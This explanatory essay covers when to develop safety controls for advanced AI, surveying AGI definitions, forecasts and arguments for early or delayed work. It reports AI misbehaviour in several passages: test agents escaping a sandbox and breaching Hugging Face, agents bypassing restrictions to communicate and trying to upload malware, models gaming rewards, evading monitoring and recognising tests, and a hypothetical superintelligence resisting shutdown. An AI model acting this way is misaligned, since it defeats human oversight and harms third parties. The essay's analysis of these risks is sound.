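# Developing Safety Controls for Advanced AI Before It Arrives

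## What safety controls are, and what "before capable systems exist" means

A safety control for artificial intelligence (AI) is any technical or organisational measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include laws, locked server rooms, and training a system to refuse certain requests. Regulators expect the makers of aircraft and reactors to show that their safety controls work before operation begins. AI developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, when there may be little time left to build controls for abilities nobody planned. Some researchers have therefore argued, since at least 2019, that controls for highly capable AI should exist before the AI does. How far that is possible, and whether starting early is better than waiting, depends a good deal on what "control" and "before" mean, and people use both words loosely.

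### Control measures in safety engineering

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, gives the standard definition of a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". Two notes add that any process, policy, device or practice can count as a control, and that controls may not always have the effect people intended or assumed. ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, repeats the definition and both notes word for word, so the wording is also used in the railway sector.

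ISO's definition is wider than AI safety needs, since "risk" there covers good surprises as well as bad ones. But ISO usually expresses risk through its sources, the events that might follow, their likelihood and their consequences, and the last two give a workable narrower sense: a safety control lowers the likelihood of a harmful event or the severity of its consequences. (Some AI researchers use "control" for something more specific, the supervision of a model that its developers do not trust. That is one kind of control among many.)

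Controls can prevent an accident, detect it or limit its damage. In a kitchen, a hob that switches itself off when a pan boils dry prevents a fire. A smoke alarm detects a fire while someone can still act. A fire blanket and a closed door are part of the response and limit how much burns. ISO's second note applies to all of these controls. For example, a smoke alarm with a flat battery doesn't work, but the household may be less careful because it is there. Detection is also of little use if nobody has prepared a response, which is easy to forget when the alarm is sophisticated software and the response is only a written plan.

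### Developer, in-built and surrounding controls

In January 2019, Salmon, Hancock and Carden grouped the controls that future AI would need by where each one acts. They drew on human factors and ergonomics, the study of how people and machines work together. Their article appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, under a title ending in "we need to act now".

Their first group, developer controls, applies to the people and companies that build AI. For example, a company might require models with more dangerous abilities to go through more testing before release, or require the computers to be secure before training begins.

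In-built controls are part of the system itself. The 2019 article listed "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules. Today these controls come mostly from training. Developers train chatbots to refuse help with building weapons. In September 2026, an OpenAI research executive told reporters that the company had taken care to teach its model GPT-6 Astra to stay within what the user intended (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

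The remaining group, surrounding controls, consists of regulation, codes of practice, monitoring and infrastructure in the world where the system operates. One example is software that reads a model's written reasoning as the model works and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Another is a power company's plan for running the grid by hand if it has to disconnect its AI agents.

The groups overlap. A law requiring a laboratory to test its models is part of the surrounding world, but it acts on developers. The groups also depend on one another. Monitoring software can only catch what a model writes down, and OpenAI says Astra proved harder to monitor when evaluators tested its ability to escape oversight. Fried reports that the company called the decline serious. Its chief scientist named several possible remedies. Some would improve the monitor, for instance by having it read the model's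 internal activations, and another would get the model to write out more of its reasoning. A surrounding control had weakened because of something inside the system, and part of the repair may have to be made there too.

Salmon, Hancock and Carden argued that AI needs new controls because many controls on human behaviour rely on consciousness, emotions and moral values, and a machine needs none of these to do harm. They imagined a system tasked with preventing HIV that decides to kill everyone who carries the virus. The mechanism, in which a system reaches its goal by a route nobody wanted, has held up better than the example itself, which looks crude beside the systems of 2026. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models get better at gaming the rewards in their training as they become more capable, and will bypass safety guardrails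 if cheating raises the score.

The 2019 article said, with the qualifier "arguably", that all three sets of controls "require development and testing immediately". According to the article, the methods for this already existed. Researchers could model the controls in a given system, model how an advanced AI would probably behave among them, look for gaps, design new controls and run the model again. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes a later three-year, publicly funded project to design and test controls in each group. Human-factors researchers have since published longer research agendas. The 2019 article is short, reports no experiments and does not compare an early start with a later one. It is a useful guide to where controls can go, but the claim that work must start immediately needs a separate argument.

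### Before what? Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Salmon, Hancock and Carden argued for developing safety controls before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. In 2019 they cited estimates that AGI would arrive between 2029 and the end of the century.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. People now use the term to mean at least three different things.

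One meaning is economic. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on both autonomy and the state of the labour market, since the work that counts as economically valuable changes. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI, as heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported.

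Another meaning comes from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, gives each a weight of 10%, and adapts tests designed for people. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The scores are out of date, but the unevenness they showed is a large part of why people still disagree. On this measure, a system can excel at mathematics and still not qualify. The measure also leaves out autonomous action, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. Many safety controls are designed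 to deal with such action.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI rate a system on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them compared with skilled adults, rather than setting a single threshold. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels: "Competent" at the 50th percentile across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. This is the most useful of the three approaches for planning controls, because each level can have its own controls and deadline.

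The disagreement became very public in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the release of GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and the head of the chip maker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which adds that no generally accepted test exists. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article from the same month, found that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

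Planners don't need agreement on what counts as AGI, because harm depends on particular abilities, and those can arrive well before that agreement. Astra, for example, needed controls on its hacking ability whether or not it is AGI. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

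### Four moments at which a control can fall due

Even a model with known abilities arrives in stages. Its developer trains it, uses it in-house and releases it, and then it spreads. A control can be needed before any one of these stages.

Some safety controls have to be ready before training because developers cannot easily add them afterwards. These include the choice of training material and the security of the computers that will hold the model. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told Mills that the company delayed pre-training (the first long stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Developers who do this need to establish that the supervising models are reliable before the run begins.

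The next deadline for safety controls is before internal use, which includes testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These models were unreleased, so a control scheduled for release day would have come too late. People at Anthropic, OpenAI and in the wider research community are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills quotes Anthropic's answer that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the breach shows that this is right.

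Most formal controls apply at release. Many companies have written capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require specified controls. OpenAI's "critical" level is one example. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach it, the company, acting under its own rules, slowed the release to add safety testing, then limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers. The American government's review of new models before release is voluntary and explicitly carries no power of preclearance, and Europe has no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

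The last deadline is widespread use, which applies to many surrounding controls, such as a bank patching its software or a legislature passing a law. Widespread use can follow release very quickly. OpenAI opened Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and announced access for paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers "in the coming days". No legislature can pass a law that quickly, so the real deadline for slow surrounding controls falls well before release. A model could also reach other hands through theft, without any release. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its best researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

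### Where AI stands in December 2026

Public models are a poor guide to how much time is left. Mills reports, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The same sources said the internal models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the insiders think this can be fixed, and others want training to stop. The internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. AI leaders have long forecast that point, and many of the most demanding controls are meant for it.

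Forecasts of that point differ by decades. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who write for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all expected that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

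The other main forecast is much slower. Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, said 2047.

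Differences in definition only partly explain this gap. The panel's conditions on price and availability push its date back, but the AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for ability and still expects it sooner. Timing explains some of the gap. The panel answered months before Astra and before METR's estimate, and AI had nearly reached one of its year-end forecasts before the survey closed. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May that year. But the November forecast rests heavily on one estimate with a wide range (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate), and Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling. The newer forecast probably deserves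 more weight, but it would be overconfident to rule out either.

"Before capable systems exist" therefore has no single date, because it depends on which level of capability and which of the four moments is meant. For AI that can break out of a test environment and into another company's systems, the time before internal use has passed, so reliable containment is late. Monitoring that depends on a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective on models already in use. Controls for AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything are not late yet. How early they are depends on the forecast and on lead time, the time from starting work on a control to having it in working use. Work on a control with a lead time of five years should already have started if the AI Futures Project is right, but could wait until the 2040s if the panel's median forecast is right.

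## The case for developing controls early and the case for waiting

Forecasts and lead times do not settle when work on a control should start. Someone who expects AI to overtake the best human experts by 2028 may think controls designed today will be useless, and someone who expects it in the 2040s may still want to begin now. People who favour an early start rely mostly on four arguments: that there may be only one chance, that the warning may be too short, that technologies become harder to change as they spread, and that conclusive evidence comes too late. The best-known sceptics are the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their reasons differ, and some of what they recommend is itself early work on controls.

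### There may be only one chance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and McLean, Salmon and other human-factors researchers have since taken it up. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people in practically every field. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would have reason to stop them from switching it off or changing its goals.
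2. It would probably be able to stop them.
3. People could then not learn from the failure and try again.
4. Controls on such an AI therefore have to work the first time, so people have to develop and test them before it exists.

In most safety engineering, people build something, watch it fail, find out why and improve it, and the failures are bad but limited. The one-chance argument applies only to an AI capable enough to stop people from fixing the problem after a failure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not that capable. People discovered the breach, investigated it and went on working on containment.

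*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly. That would leave developers little time to get controls right by practising on weaker systems. One of its examples is the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. But Go favours fast progress because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Much of what would make an AI impossible to stop, such as acquiring money or persuading officials, gives slower and messier feedback.

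The same premises also count against early controls, because starting ten years earlier does not help if the controls would fail anyway. An AI this capable could probably rewrite its own software or design a successor, and controls that developers built into the first version might not survive into later ones. A system that could defeat every attempt to switch it off might also get past the locked doors and monitoring software around it.

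Bostrom offers a partial answer, arguing that an AI would usually try to keep its goals when it redesigned itself, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. If so, good goals could last through many redesigns, while a restriction that got in the way of the AI's goals would not. This supports early research on how to give an AI the right goals and how to check that it has them, but gives much less support to early work on barriers. That conclusion is narrower than the one people often draw from the one-chance argument.

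Someone who accepts the one-chance argument and doubts that any control would last has a better reason to delay the AI than to develop controls quickly. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response.

### The warning may be shorter than the work

A less dramatic argument for starting early is that a control may take longer to build than the warning time allows. If a control takes five years to build and the first clear warning comes two years before people need the control, work that starts at the warning will finish three years late. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) applies this argument to government. It assumes that AI as disruptive as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years and that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern it,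 and concludes that society should not wait.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would never be a clear warning that AGI was coming. He took his title from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, only three of eight groups responded. When one student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded 10% of the time.

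Yudkowsky argues that people check whether others look worried, while the others are trying to look calm. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but people leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish. He expected plenty of evidence that advanced AI was coming, but no shared signal that would let people act on it without that risk.

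He also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know less, so they get even less warning. This gap in knowledge matters more now that the leading companies hold back models far stronger than their public ones.

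Surveys of experts may not help much. Yudkowsky cites one of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the forecast was 121 years. Readers pointed out under Yudkowsky's essay that the group asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years with the wording is a poor basis for deciding to wait.

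He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. He argues that anyone who wanted to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule of what to do later and when to start, and that without one they would be procrastinating. It is fair to ask for such a schedule from anyone who wants to wait on AI controls.

The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look because Yudkowsky chose them knowing how they ended. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when the technology really was fifty years away. The cases show that an expert's sense that a technology is far off is weak evidence of when it will arrive, but they don't show that the warning will be short. People can also create an alarm. One reader observed that we respond to fire alarms partly because of childhood drills, and suggested choosing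 a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone and training people to act on it. AI companies have since written capability thresholds that are close to this idea.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. According to the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and the creation of art as signs that AGI was near, but AI reached each of them without wide agreement that it was. By September there were many warning signs, and people still disagreed about the danger. In one week that month, laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the European Union called for limits on AI, while President Trump said that he had no concerns about extinction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*.

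But Yudkowsky also thought that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid, and in the same month the president of OpenAI said that the company had reached it, so embarrassment is no longer the main obstacle. The danger has also become visible while people could still respond. The forum essay *My p(doom) is 17.42%* reports that its author has become more hopeful over the past year that people would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it. Many in AI safety had feared a sudden jump from no risk to a powerful and dangerous system.

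There have been warnings, but little agreement about what they mean. A company or agency that can act alone has had enough warning to start work. Laws and treaties need many people to agree, and waiting for a sign that everyone accepts looks like a bad plan for those.

### Designs and institutions become harder to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries, laws and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of early controls conclude that people should shape AI now, before it becomes hard to change.

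AI is spreading quickly enough for this to be a real concern. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Political institutions could also become hard to change. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people take care to reinforce those institutions' local foundations. Whoever gained that power would presumably not want to give it up. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly worries that companies could use AI to create or preserve monopolies and that politicians could use it against their opponents.

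The obvious objection to early controls is that people don't yet know what to steer towards, which is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that supporters tend to leave out. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Early controls based on that view would have targeted dust and missed the larger problems that cars later caused. Collingridge thought people should keep technologies easy to correct, rather than try to forecast better, so that mistakes would do less harm when they came to light. For AI, this favours a working way to disconnect AI agents from a power grid over a detailed rule about how the agents should reason.

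Established technologies can sometimes be replaced. In a speech during UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun recalled that internet companies in the late 1990s had to buy proprietary hardware and operating systems from firms such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, open-source software on ordinary machines had replaced those systems. He expects the same to happen in AI. But the open-source systems won because they were cheaper and more convenient. A safer but more expensive design would lack that advantage and might need legal backing to replace an established one.

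### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They say it aims to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Because controls can become entrenched, Collingridge's problem applies to bad controls as well as to bad technology.

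In some ways the evidence is getting worse, although people who want to wait usually assume it will improve. The report says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In February, the report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Only three months later, METR's measurement was about three hours. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the upward trend is clear enough.

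In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. They did not wait for proof that a model had helped to build one. The safeguards may have been unnecessary, but the companies could probably have loosened them later without much trouble.

The dilemma is an incomplete argument for starting early because it identifies two kinds of mistake without establishing which is worse or more likely. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so a government could accept all of it and still decide to wait.

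Developing a control is also easier to reverse than imposing one. A laboratory can spend a year on a new way to monitor models and then drop it, at the cost of some salaries and computing time. Repealing a bad law takes another law, and in the meantime companies have built their products around it. The danger of entrenchment is therefore a much better reason to delay a binding rule than to delay research. Research has drawbacks too, since the same people could be doing something else and an untested control can make people feel safer than they are, but these drawbacks are smaller and people can end them.

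### Hanson: wait unless one AI could outgrow the world

Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, compares AI to organisations such as firms, cities and nations, which are more powerful than most individuals, and in a sense smarter, yet mostly stay under control. Outsiders rarely need to know how these organisations work inside. Law, competition, social norms and politics keep them in check, and owners take care because losing control would cost them money and expose them to liability. Hanson asks why the same arrangements should not work for AI. He argues that developers should think about how they might lose control of their own systems, but that everyone else can mostly wait, particularly because people understand so little about future systems.

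Hanson made an exception for "foom", a scenario in which one small team finds a major improvement to its AI, which then helps to find more, and within hours to months the AI is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. This requires the team to leave every other AI team far behind, in addition to making fast progress and building very smart AI. Law and competition might then be unable to restrain the AI, and Hanson conceded that safety would depend more on a safe initial design. He thought a foom was much less likely than Yudkowsky did, and concluded that society gains much less from early work than its supporters believe.

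In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Robin Hanson argued that spending money on the problem now requires a compelling reason, because people will know more about it later and money spent now won't be available then. He expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and doubted that people had to coordinate on anything big ahead of time. By 2022 he was comparing fears about AI with fears about letting in too many immigrants or giving the next generation too much freedom, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*.

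Critics answer that foom is not the only reason for urgency. One commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a reply to Hanson, argued that the warning signs that make work worthwhile might already have passed. The commenter also cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who considers the work urgent even though he does not think foom is highly likely. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* objected that many people who expect smooth progress still worry that AI systems could seize power, and that Hanson had not said which of their premises was wrong. For instance, gradual progress could end with AI systems running so much of the economy and the armed forces that people could no longer take back control.

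Hanson was probably right that foom is a demanding scenario. Nothing public in 2026 suggests that one small team has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, and at least two companies have very strong internal models. But by his test, more work is justified now than in 2019. The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of concrete sign he had in mind. Developers' incentive to look after their own systems did not prevent it, and the victim was a company that had not built the agents.

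Hanson's preferred remedy would also need preparation. He has suggested rules that would make developers liable for risks from AI that becomes powerful very quickly. The forum post *Foom Liability* builds on this and proposes that the most ambitious laboratories carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Insurers would have to work out how to price the policies, and courts or legislatures would have to decide what counts as a claim. This surrounding control would take a long time to set up and would be of little use if it came after the accident.

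### LeCun: nobody can make safe what nobody has designed

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. In June 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since neither had been invented yet (Fortune, 2023). Turbojets later became extremely reliable. That October he told the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models was like regulating jet airliners in 1925. He said the debate about existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat, according to an excerpt reposted by Today in the Markets.

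The comparison has some force, because engineers in 1925 could not have written useful rules about turbine blades. But Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930, so by LeCun's earlier date there was already a design to think about. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators could study crashes. The comparison therefore holds only if people will also be able to investigate AI failures and try again, which they could not do if the one-chance argument is right.

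LeCun has not changed his conclusion in 2026, but he now says more about what existing systems cannot do. In his UN speech he said that large language models are smart only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. He argued that AI systems can hardly improve themselves in other fields and that human-level intelligence will take much longer than two or three years. He also compared limiting access to AI for security reasons with limiting the printing press in the 15th century. In Seoul in October he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an AI with superpowers could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) also reports that he said AI development is safer than building jets if people set appropriate safety standards.

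With that proviso, LeCun concedes much of the case for early work, because someone has to develop the standards. Discussing the Hugging Face breach, he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes had been "leaky and horribly designed". He was arguing that the agents did only what people had asked them to do and that nobody should be frightened. But if he is right, developers could have prevented the breach with better containment built before the test began, which is a good argument for working on such controls early.

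His point about self-improvement matters more for the timing. Coding and mathematics make up a large part of AI research, so an AI that improved only in those fields could still speed up the development of its successors. It might then stall on work that no computer can check, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is betting that the next revolution will come from systems that understand the physical world. If he is right, some in-built controls for language models will be obsolete before the most dangerous systems arrive. Toby Ord calls this risk of starting early "nearsightedness", meaning that early work loses value because researchers do not yet know what form the threat will take.

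### Narayanan and Kapoor: strengthen society instead of restricting AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal", a term they also apply to electricity and the internet, so it does not imply that AI is unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They expect it to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new ability has much effect.

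Economic theory gives some support to the idea of slow change. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. AI may do most tasks very quickly, but the tasks that people still do slowly hold back the whole. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5% once AI has automated nearly all the weak links, but that this may take decades. He still takes the possibility of catastrophic cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously. (Jones has since gone to work for Anthropic, on leave from Stanford.)

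Narayanan and Kapoor accept that dangers from AI can arrive quickly even if economic change is slow. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they noted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

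They oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention, though they would accept it with a stronger justification. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An order forbidding a company to release a model because someone might misuse it could do all three. They consider testing before release a much milder intervention and think it could give defenders more time.

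Kapoor and Narayanan object to stricter limits mainly because they would take great effort to enforce and would not last. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. The basic techniques are public, and rivals, particularly states, can match the leading models within months. Restricting a few companies would therefore work for some time and then fail. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, so that no single failure is decisive.

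In practice, Kapoor and Narayanan want a great deal of early work, most of it outside the AI companies, so their position offers little support for doing nothing yet. Resilience consists largely of surrounding controls, many of which are slow to build. The two complain that governments have been reluctant to invest in these controls, and warn that policymakers who don't may end up with restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

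Resilience also leaves a gap, because it protects people against AI that has spread, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach were still being tested. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discussed that breach and several like it in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They describe agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that tried to upload malicious software to a software repository. They present their view as a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community, much of which sees a crisis in how developers shape models' goals. Better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the damage, but only the developer could have contained the agents.

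### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement about timing depends on how fast AI will improve. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, so even a large panel of experts could not rule out either side's view. Whether AI keeps speeding up AI research is probably the most useful thing to watch. If the speedup grows beyond the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, LeCun's claim that self-improvement hardly reaches beyond coding and mathematics will matter less, because those fields will have been enough to accelerate AI research. If the speedup levels off as the remaining work becomes harder to check, there will be more time to develop controls than the AI Futures Project expects.

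The sides also disagree about whether weaker systems will reveal the problems of stronger ones. Hanson and LeCun both expect trouble to build up gradually and visibly. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives this view some support. It reports that in early 2026 models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but finds that the improvement was not enough to match the higher stakes. Gradual progress would also give less warning than it seems to if models behave well only when they recognise a test. Research on detecting that behaviour is useful to both sides, since it would show whether waiting is safe.

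Whether a failure can be reversed is the hardest of these questions to test. A company can recover from a hack, but no one can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are circulating publicly, and no one could undo the loss of control that Bostrom describes. The sceptics' case depends on smaller failures coming first and on people learning enough from them. The Hugging Face breach fits the first assumption. The second depends on what developers and governments do next, so sceptics who cite such incidents as a reason for calm also need someone to be working on the controls needed in response.

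## What safety work done in advance has achieved so far

People have prepared for dangerous technologies before, and some of those efforts are old enough to judge. In 2015 MIRI published two case studies by its researcher Katja Grace, one on the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep nuclear research secret and one on the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) lists features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed, such as starting fifteen years or more before the danger, getting little feedback along the way and having the support of few leading scientists. Grace wanted to know whether these features are in fact rare among efforts that worked.

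Early efforts of this kind have been hard to find. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a list from the same research project, has only four entries. All four concern nuclear weapons. Three are actions by Szilárd, and the fourth is a novel by H. G. Wells. The known cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the precautions that produced results. Grace found that the main actions around Asilomar had largely achieved their immediate goals, but added that this was perhaps to be expected of actions "chosen after the fact for being important". Post-quantum cryptography and the best-known AI safety papers are famous for similar reasons. Such cases can show how early work succeeds or fails, but they can't show how often it does either.

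### Szilárd and nuclear secrecy

Szilárd filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. As the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Restricted Data, nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of atoms that makes such a bomb possible. The British War Office refused Szilárd's request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in February 1936, after he explained that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The patent neither hid the technology nor brought it to the military's attention. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study, it is unclear which of these he wanted.

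After fission was discovered in late 1938, Szilárd and several colleagues asked physicists and journal editors to hold back sensitive papers so that Germany could not use them. This early push for secrecy came largely from a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilárd. Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that American-born physicists were so unused to military applications that they hardly realised what needed doing.

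Many scientists withheld results. But in France, Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. His refusal largely ended the effort to withhold results, and MIRI concludes that the paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilárd's work probably slowed the German project in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, since the Germans ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt that atomic bombs were feasible. Roosevelt's government set up a committee, but it does not appear to have caused the American programme to accelerate later.

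Szilárd was right about the chain reaction, the bomb and its importance in the war, but his foresight achieved very little. Keeping the research secret required every competent laboratory to cooperate, so one refusal could undo it. A control that a single company can adopt by itself doesn't have this weakness.

### The Asilomar conference

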